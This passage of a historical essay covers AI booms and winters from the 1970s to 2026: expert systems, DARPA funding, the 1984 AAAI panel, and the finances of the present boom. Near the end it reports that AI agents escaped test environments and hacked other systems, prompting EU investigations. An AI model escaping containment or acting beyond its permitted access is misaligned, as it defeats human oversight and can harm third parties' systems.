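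The winter began earlier and lasted much longer for neural network researchers. Two of the main American groups had given up by about 1966, and funding was still scarce in the early 1980s. The new textbooks gave students little reason to take up the subject. Patrick Winston's, the most widely used, never mentioned it. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed it in two sentences, on the grounds that no learning program that started from a random network had met "with any degree of success".

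Haigh's figures and the participants' memories are therefore compatible, because they mostly describe different people. Growth may even have made the shortage of money feel worse. DARPA's AI budget was level from 1975 to 1976. Suppose that it had stayed level from 1973 to 1978. SIGART's membership nearly tripled in those years and American prices rose by nearly half, so the money available per member would have bought about a quarter as much as before:

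1 ÷ (2.82 × 1.47) ≈ 0.24

Most members never applied to DARPA, so the true figure for researchers must have been higher. But the calculation shows how a field can grow quickly while the people in it find grants harder to get.

Haigh is right that the 1970s were not an AI winter, if a winter requires both funding and interest to fall across the whole field. Interest grew, and nobody has shown that total funding fell. His title, "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", describes Britain less well, because the best-known laboratory there broke up and the main funder lost faith in the field. The membership of an American society is weak evidence about what happened in Britain.

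### From search to stored knowledge

In a briefing in May 1975, during the supposed winter, Feigenbaum described a field in good spirits that was changing direction. In its first decade, researchers had mainly looked for better ways to search. Some had built general theorem provers, which could work on any problem stated in logic. These had found only shallow proofs, partly because simple problems became very complicated when translated into logic. By 1975 the main question was how to store and use knowledge about a subject. Rich later wrote in a textbook that "intelligence requires knowledge" was one of the few firm results of twenty years' work.

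Edward Shortliffe and others developed MYCIN at Stanford from 1972. The program advised doctors on bacterial infections and which antibiotics to use. It had several hundred rules from specialists, each of the form "if these findings are present, then this bacterium is likely, with this degree of certainty". Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards from a possible conclusion, and it prompted the doctor for any missing facts.

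Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN had to combine weak clues. Suppose that one rule supports a certain bacterium with a strength of 0.6 and another rule, using separate evidence, supports it with 0.5. The second rule removes half of the remaining doubt:

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis. For each patient, eight outside specialists judged ten prescriptions without knowing where they came from. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. Five specialists on Stanford's staff scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and a medical student scored 30%. This was a far stricter test than Clarkson's comparison of his investment program with one bank officer. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two judgements out of eighty, which suggests that it did about as well as good specialists on one disease.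 Even so, no hospital adopted it for routine use. Its successor, EMYCIN, kept the reasoning method but left out the medical rules so that other people could add rules for their own subjects.

Minsky worked on a different way to store knowledge. From 1974 he promoted frames, which are records of typical objects or events. Each frame has slots for particular facts, and many slots contain a default value that the program assumes until it learns otherwise. Frames also form hierarchies, so a frame for playpens can take over facts from a more general frame for enclosures. They might have helped with Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box in the pen:

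| Slot | Frame for a writing pen | Frame for a playpen |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Tool | Enclosure |
| Usual size | Fits in a pocket | Over a metre across |
| Usual contents | Ink | A small child, toys |

If a third frame gives the size of a toy box, a program can rule out the writing pen because the box won't fit inside it. But somebody still had to write all the frames, and nobody knew how many a program would need to understand an ordinary newspaper. Programmers today use a similar arrangement in object-oriented programming, which developed around the same time.

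Prolog, the language based on logic, came from Marseille, where Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel wrote the first version in 1972 with help from Kowalski's ideas. At Edinburgh, David Warren then developed the version that influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. A short Prolog program looks like this:

```
parent(ann, dee).
parent(ann, ben).
parent(ben, cal).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
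```

The last line is the grandparent rule from the first section, with the conclusion written first. If someone asks for Ann's grandchildren, Prolog first tries her child Dee, finds no children, goes back, and tries Ben, whose child is Cal. Prolog is searching a tree, so combinatorial explosion remains a danger, and a program with its rules in a bad order can run forever.

Expectations also fell during the decade for SHRDLU, the program whose conversation about blocks had impressed even Lighthill. Winograd later said he had carefully scripted its famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even with blocks. Other researchers had hoped to extend its methods to ordinary language, but this did not happen.

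Feigenbaum saw the main weakness of the new approach as early as 1975. To build a program like DENDRAL, an AI researcher had to spend day after day drawing facts and rules of thumb out of a specialist. He warned that the field might still be doing this well into the 21st century unless programs learned to extract knowledge from data themselves. One program, Meta-DENDRAL, had already done so on a small scale. It had worked out rules, which DENDRAL's chemists had not previously spelled out, for how certain acids break up in a mass spectrometer. Feigenbaum was right about what the field needed, though the systems that eventually learned from data on a large scale were neural networks.

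His forecasts for the next five years were less accurate. He thought that a program able to write a small computer's operating system from a description might be possible by 1980. He also expected models of human short-term memory to become so accurate that psychologists would lose interest in the subject, but they have not. He was probably writing with ARPA in mind, which makes his confidence somewhat weaker evidence. He worried that funding for basic research on knowledge was thin, but his complaint was about priorities, and he fully expected the field to advance.

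### How the dates 1974 to 1980 became standard

The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, so nobody in the 1970s called the decade a winter. TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term* summarises a podcast interview with Haigh, which TWiT's *Welcome to the Pitt* (2026) dates to 21 January. According to this summary, the early panel discussions did not mention a previous winter, and writers in the 1990s, especially MIT insiders, relabelled the late 1970s as a time of worldwide retrenchment. Haigh now accepts that there was a "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, but not a general freeze.

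Crevier's 1993 history, which includes Moravec's story about teaching researchers a lesson, gave later writers much of their material. In his account of Edinburgh, which he first wrote in 1994, Howe called the decade after Lighthill "the so-called 'AI Winter'". But writers had not yet settled on using the label for the 1970s. The 2003 edition of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook used it for the slump after the expert-systems boom.

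The exact dates seem to come mostly from the internet. By October 2014, Wikipedia's *AI winter* listed two major winters, in 1974–80 and 1987–93. In January 2021 the article gave the same dates and had a section on "the setbacks of 1974". Little of what that section describes happened in 1974. It covers the Lighthill report of 1973, the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, and the mistaken story that DARPA cancelled a speech contract in 1974. It also describes the "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, but names Sussex and Essex among the universities where research continued.

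Academic papers repeat the story too, sometimes with new mistakes. *A brief history of AI* (2021), a review article about how to prevent another winter, puts the major funding cuts in the late 1960s and claims that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports were mostly about neural networks. The ALPAC report was about translation, and Lighthill judged neural networks more favorably than robots.

| Account | When the first winter was |
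|---|---|
| Howe | About 1973 to 1983 |
| Wikipedia, 2014 and 2021 | 1974 to 1980 |
| *A brief history of AI* | From the cuts of the late 1960s until the 1980s |

Haigh blames online summaries more than scholarly histories for the usual dates. He is probably right about the dates, but participants had introduced the idea of a 1970s winter before Wikipedia existed. He also notes that insiders such as Nils Nilsson, Margaret Boden and Michael Wooldridge organised their histories of AI around changes in government funding. A historian who focuses on funding will naturally notice the laboratories that had the most to lose.

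Galanos, in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters*, wants to drop the seasonal metaphor because it suggests that research stopped, when it continued, often under other names. This describes the 1980s well, when many neural network researchers avoided the term AI, but it fits the 1970s less well. Galanos's main example from that decade is packet switching, which sends data through a network in small pieces. AI researchers benefited from it, but it was not AI research under another name.

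In a 2023 talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh treats AI as a brand. He argues that whether people called a piece of work AI depended more on who did it, where, and with whose money than on its technical content, and he gives speech recognition as one example. This makes the field hard to measure, for Haigh as well as others, because counting only the people or papers labeled AI misses work done under other names. McCarty (2025), in *History of artificial intelligence*, says Haigh is expanding his articles into a short book about the brand.

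Galanos also tells a story that supports the metaphor. Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, the year Lighthill wrote his report. When he finished, he could not find a job, and most AI researchers thought his work on neural networks was bound to fail.

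## The second boom, the phrase "AI winter" and the lessons drawn from it, 1980–2026

A few years after Hinton failed to find a job, almost anyone with a few months' experience of symbolic AI could get a well-paid one. Companies had begun to buy expert systems. The best known was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON took a customer's order and worked out everything the factory needed to build the machine. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the first version had 480 rules. XCON reportedly cut months from delivery times, because DEC no longer had to review and test each order at length.

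MYCIN had worked backwards from a possible diagnosis. XCON worked forwards from the order and added parts until no more rules applied. Three invented rules show the method:

```
IF there is a disk drive and no controller for it   THEN add a controller
IF there is a controller and no free slot for it    THEN add a cabinet
IF there is a cabinet and no power cable for it     THEN add a cable
```

An order for one disk drive may trigger all three rules. If DEC brings out a drive with a built-in controller, the first rule will add an unnecessary part, and the other two may add a cabinet and a cable for it. Somebody has to notice the mistake and rewrite the rule, and similar mistakes can appear whenever the products change.

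By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Whether they were worth the money depends on which account of the savings is right. Haigh repeats DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. In 2014 Wikipedia gave the figure as $40 million over six years, while *A brief history of AI* describes it as extra revenue over nearly four. If each of the 59 cost DEC $100,000 a year, which is a guess, the total was $5.9 million a year. That is small compared with savings of $40 million a year, but $40 million over six years is only $6.7 million a year, and the staff would have used up nearly all of it.

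### Money from companies and governments

Senator's conference paper (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares this boom with the present one and puts corporate investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Adjusted for inflation, that was about ten times what ARPA had spent on basic AI research in total up to 1975. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built expert systems for their own use. New companies sold "shells" like EMYCIN, which had a reasoning method but no rules. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run LISP. Peter Hart, who had worked on Shakey, recalled that a new venture seemed to appear every week.

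Fear of Japan drew the American and British governments into the boom. Japan had set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project according to Wikipedia, or more than $1.3 billion according to *A brief history of AI*. Feigenbaum, who co-founded three AI companies, campaigned for an American response, "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Armer had made a similar argument about the Soviet Union in 1960. Britain started the Alvey programme, and DARPA started Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over ten years and had 92 projects at 60 institutions by 1985. DARPA had promised Congress direct military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. The plan assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved.

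### The panel of 1984

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) met in Austin, Texas, in August 1984. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, introduced a panel there by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published transcript of the panel, is the usual source for the phrase "AI winter".

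McDermott sketched a worst case in which, within five years, the big projects failed, companies lost interest and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He did not think this very likely. He said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", so the phrase was evidently already in use. It alluded to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

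The panel's other speakers were John McDermott, the designer of XCON; Roger Schank, who worked on language at Yale and had started companies; B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University; Ron Ohlander of DARPA; and Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for the journal *Science*. Minsky was not on the panel, though later accounts often name him as a speaker. The transcript mentions him only because Waldrop had met him that week at a seminar run by the novelist Isaac Asimov.

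Nobody on the panel described the chain reaction in the 2014 Wikipedia article, in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press and leads to funding cuts and then the end of serious research. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He worried that large companies had set up AI groups with people who had hardly any training in the subject, and that these groups would produce less than their employers expected. The presidents of the companies would then complain about the millions they had wasted to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above DARPA.

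Schank also feared that the boom was bad for research while it lasted. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money for science than scientists to spend it on. A former student thought doomsday had already arrived, because the conference had no content. Schank told the audience that a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years, and he now admitted that he had not.

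John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would turn against AI. They might overestimate what a program could do, how easy it was to build, how often such projects succeeded or how often the results were right, but he thought experience would leave them better informed in each case. His own customers usually expected less of a system than he did. His argument was reasonable given that his own system worked, but most companies buying shells did not have someone like him to build a system for them.

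Ohlander correctly expected a shakeout among the makers of machines and expert systems. He also expected government funding to hold up and probably grow. Chandrasekaran hoped for an "AI dusk" instead of a winter, with a smaller and less fragile bubble.

The speakers and audience remembered setbacks from the previous two decades, but nobody called the 1970s a winter or mentioned Lighthill. Someone in the audience recalled that people had perceived DARPA's speech programme as a failure and that severe cuts had followed, and asked what would be different this time. Ohlander had not been at DARPA then, but he had asked people who were. He believed that managers had sacrificed the speech programme to make room for new things, and that most of the AI programme had stayed intact. He put the chances of a repeat at "nil". Chandrasekaran brought up machine translation but rejected the comparison, because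 translation had relied on too few ideas. A mathematician in the audience remembered a different bust, in the late 1960s, when universities had trained too many mathematicians and many could not find jobs.

This supports Haigh's view that the idea of a general winter in the 1970s came later. It also shows that Drew McDermott and Schank did not rely on that idea when they gave their warning in 1984; they were worried by what they saw around them.

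### The collapse of the market and the cuts

The Lisp machine market collapsed first. By 1987 general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp at least as well and cost much less. According to Wikipedia, an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. This was a failure of one kind of computer, since expert systems could run on the cheaper machines.

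Expert systems had separate problems. Senator explains that empty shells were hard to sell because most of the cost lay in collecting the knowledge to put in them. Kube-Dojo's *The Second AI Winter* points out that specialists struggled to put much of their professional judgement into words. The finished systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable on cases at the edge of their rules or outside them. Many also handled only a small part of a job. Even a program that diagnosed illnesses perfectly would not save a doctor much time, because doctors spend most of their time on other things.

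Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of research laboratories at about the same time, and startups sold both. Databases made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Companies that bought expert systems to save on experts had to hire new experts to maintain the systems.

At DARPA, Jack Schwartz took over the computing office in 1987. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding "deeply and brutally". DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of that year. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without meeting its main goals. Haigh thinks that Drew McDermott's worst case came true "just as described", but it came true only in part:

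| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA gave up the vehicle in 1987 and cut AI, but the programme lasted until 1993 |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere | It missed its main goals |
| Every startup fails | Most Lisp companies failed; the Carnegie Group and Inference lasted until other firms bought them in the late 1990s |
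| Large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field |
| Nobody can get money for AI | Funding fell sharply, but some projects survived |
| Everybody renames their projects | Many did, using names such as "informatics" and "machine learning" |

Interest in AI fell along with funding. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in books less than a third as often as at its peak. When Melanie Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, advisers told her to keep the phrase off her job applications, she recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Between 1993 and 1995, researchers were still worrying about a winter, according to *Whither AI* (Grosz, 2005). At least in the United States and Britain, this was a real AI winter by the definition that the 1970s fail to meet. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and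 early 1990s.

### Hendler's three causes

In 2008 James Hendler, a computer scientist who had managed a DARPA programme, published an analysis of the 1980s collapse. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), a paper on how researchers should talk to journalists, summarises the three causes he gave. First, governments had cut basic research in the 1970s, and the effect took five to ten years to appear because existing projects ran their course. Second, AI researchers "disowned" expert systems in favour of topics on which they had made less progress. Third, computers became so cheap that they upset the balance of power in research.

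The 1984 transcript has good evidence that AI researchers disowned their field's successes. Schank told a property developer who wanted to build a business park for expert systems that he didn't much believe in them. He also repeated a joke by a colleague, who had heard him explain that his educational software used ideas from AI but had no AI in it and replied, "Oh, sort of like expert systems, huh?" *AI growing up* describes the same habit later, when researchers distanced themselves from Deep Blue after it beat Kasparov, on the grounds that a chess program without intelligence was not AI. This habit makes it hard for the field to point to successes when a sponsor asks for them.

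The argument about the delayed effects of cuts is weaker. Hendler thought that more basic research in the 1970s might have fixed the brittleness of expert systems, and that by the late 1980s the supply of new ideas had run out. But nobody has shown that DARPA's total spending on AI collapsed in the 1970s. Learning from enormous amounts of data eventually fixed the brittleness, and in 1980 nobody had the data or the computers for it. Hendler also applied his theory in 2008, when he saw American and European funders moving towards applications again and warned of a winter in the 2010s. Instead, that decade brought the boom in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

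### The usual lessons in both cycles

Senator's most obvious lesson is that researchers should be careful about their claims, because exaggerated promises bring cuts. This fits the British part of the first cycle, where Lighthill used broken promises as his main evidence, better than the American part, where the speech researchers largely kept their promises and lost their funding anyway. In the second cycle, DARPA failed to deliver a vehicle it had promised, but the federal budget was also under pressure, and the deepest cuts followed the arrival of a sceptical new manager, as they had in 1975.

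Exaggerated claims about AI often don't reduce its funding. Mitchell collects predictions that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020, including Elon Musk's promise in 2019 of more than a million within a year. The predictions all failed, but investment in AI continued to grow. Such claims probably do the most damage when a sponsor is already looking for something to cut.

In the 1970s a handful of officials at DARPA and the SRC could change the direction of AI, which supports the idea that a field with few sponsors is fragile. In the 1980s AI had several governments and hundreds of companies behind it, but nearly all of them expected expert systems to pay. The Americans and British were responding to Japan, and companies were copying DEC. When expert systems disappointed, many sponsors left at once. Having more sponsors therefore helps a field only if they have different reasons to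 keep funding it.

People also conclude from the 1960s that success on a toy problem does not show that a method will extend to real ones. GPS and SHRDLU are clear cases. XCON is a more troubling case because it did a real job in a factory, yet its success did not extend to most other companies. Each new subject needed its own rules, which took about as much work to collect as the last set. The researcher Doug Lenat tried to avoid this by writing down common sense once, for every program to use. His Cyc project resembled the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had thought impossible. Lenat estimated that it would take 2,000 person-years before Cyc had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has 30 million rules but has not achieved his larger goal, partly because nobody could make so much knowledge consistent.

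Missed deadlines are poor evidence that a goal is impossible. DARPA gave up on its vehicle in 1987, but in 1995 Carnegie Mellon researchers, whose work DARPA had helped fund, had a car steer itself almost all the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The Fifth Generation project was supposed to produce machines that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures, all of which language models now do. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that conversational companions were proving much harder to build than people had expected, and ChatGPT came out the next year.

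This is little comfort to anybody who invested in the wrong method. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) places expert systems on the hype curve, a graph of enthusiasm, disappointment and eventual recovery that supposedly describes most new technologies, though some never recover. In 1984 an audience member in Austin asked whether AI might turn out like the dirigible. AI later recovered, but the Lisp machine mostly did not.

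Useful work continued in both lean periods. Prolog and MYCIN date from the 1970s. During the second slump, researchers developed backpropagation further, built Deep Blue, and worked on statistical methods later used in search engines and fraud detection. A DARPA planning system that survived the cuts reportedly saved billions of dollars in the 1991 Gulf War. Expert systems survived modestly as rules inside ordinary business databases. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, is subtitled "After people stopped caring, artificial intelligence got more interesting." That may be true, but historians can see only the work that people finished, and nobody has a list of the ideas they dropped when they could not find a job.

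### Sponsors and debts in the present boom

Senator measures the present boom partly by the number of paper titles at the AAAI conference that mention large language models. There was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. He also cites an estimate that corporate AI investment exceeded $252 billion in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than 80 times the estimate for 1985.

ARPA's total spending on basic AI research up to 1975, adjusted for inflation, was less than one day of AI investment in 2024. Forecasts from August 2025 put spending by large technology companies alone at $364 billion for that year.

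| | About 1970 | 1985 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | ARPA in America, the SRC in Britain | Companies and governments | Customers, investors and lenders |
| Scale | Over $50 million from ARPA in all the years to 1975 | About $1 billion a year from companies | Over $252 billion from companies in 2024 |
| Users | A few laboratories | Specialists in large companies | More than a billion people |

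Debt can make a boom on this scale fragile in a new way. Large models need so much computing equipment that a company may commit itself to paying for it before it has the customers. Take an invented company with revenue of $10 billion a year that has promised to spend $100 billion on computing over the next five years:

| Growth in revenue | Revenue in the fifth year | Revenue over all five years |
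|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | $76 billion | $198 billion |
| 20% a year | $25 billion | $89 billion |

At the lower rate, the company's revenue more than doubles and still does not cover the computing.

No AI laboratory in 1970 could have got into this position. If ARPA ended a contract, researchers could be left without work, but they owed nothing.

### What current systems can do outside a test

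Modern AI has its own toy problems. In 2021 Mitchell noted that the best programs scored higher than people on standard tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding", but the tests covered only narrow versions of these skills. A program could also do well by learning shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the training data that lead to right answers for the wrong reasons. As with SAINT's calculus examination, a high score leaves open what else the system can do.

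In 2026 AI models supplied the main ideas for a new algorithm in computer science, proved famous theorems and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Nobody had to write a separate set of rules for each subject, which the expert-systems companies had never found a way to avoid. This is the best reason to think that the present systems will not fail as expert systems did.

Economic benefits are arriving more slowly. Senator cites two figures from 2025: 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function, but 95% of companies' trial projects with generative AI were failing. Both figures predate the models of 2026, but one obstacle from the 1980s probably remains. Writing code is only part of producing software, just as diagnosis was only part of a doctor's job.

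Mistakes are also harder to trace than they were in the 1980s. When an expert system went wrong, its builders could follow the chain of rules that led to the error and correct one of them. Senator points out that a language model's knowledge may be inaccurate and is spread over so many weights that people can hardly examine it. This may be as much of a problem as brittleness for a business that wants to leave an AI system unsupervised.

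### Whether another winter is likely

The strongest argument for expecting a new bust concerns price. Lisp machines lost their market because cheaper computers became good enough, which was Hendler's third cause. The best free-to-download models, which are Chinese, are now some months behind the best American ones. If most customers decide that models this far behind are good enough, they will not pay enough to cover what the leading companies spend on computing, and a bust could follow even if AI disappoints nobody.

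A bust could also have political causes. Senator warns that competition could push companies into releasing systems before they understand the risks, and that a disaster would bring heavy regulation and dry up funding. Signs of trouble had appeared by late 2026. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that American voters sided against data centres that month in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures. The closest parallel in the first cycle is the Mansfield Amendment, which also had little to do with whether the research was succeeding.

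But people who predict winters also have a poor record. Drew McDermott is the great exception, and he thought his own scenario improbable. AIhub's *Can we avoid another “AI winter”?* (March 2020) brought together seven experts to discuss claims that one was about to begin. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (October 2022) asked whether a new winter was coming after nearly ten years of hype, and ChatGPT appeared the following month. Mitchell thought in 2021 that the cycle of springs and winters was likely to continue. Like the early forecasts of thinking machines, these warnings may prove right eventually, but an investor who acted on them in 2020 or 2022 would have missed most of the boom.

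Senator describes three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, as with expert systems; a slow deflation into realistic use; and "explosion", in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He hoped for the second and thought the third conceivable. After the results of 2026, general disillusionment with what AI can do looks unlikely, but a financial crash could happen without it. Internet companies crashed in 2000, and the internet still went on to do most of what their founders had promised.

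Investment in AI and technical progress have not always gone together in the past. AI was attracting a lot of money in 1984, but Schank complained that hardly anyone was doing science. In the 1990s, when money was scarce, researchers built much of what later made deep learning possible. They could do so because research was cheap. A graduate student could try out a new idea on an ordinary workstation, and workstations improved every year regardless of AI funding.

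Research on the largest models is now expensive, so a fall in investment would slow it more directly than the cuts of 1987 did. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model on an internal index to more computing power and organisational investment. AI may make up for some of the loss by helping to build its successors, although that work also needs computers. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called such help a major factor in recent gains.

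After a crash, the data centres would still exist, probably at lower prices, and people could keep running the models they had already downloaded. DEC's rules went out of date whenever its products changed, but a language model that can translate Russian or check a proof could still do so after its maker went bankrupt.
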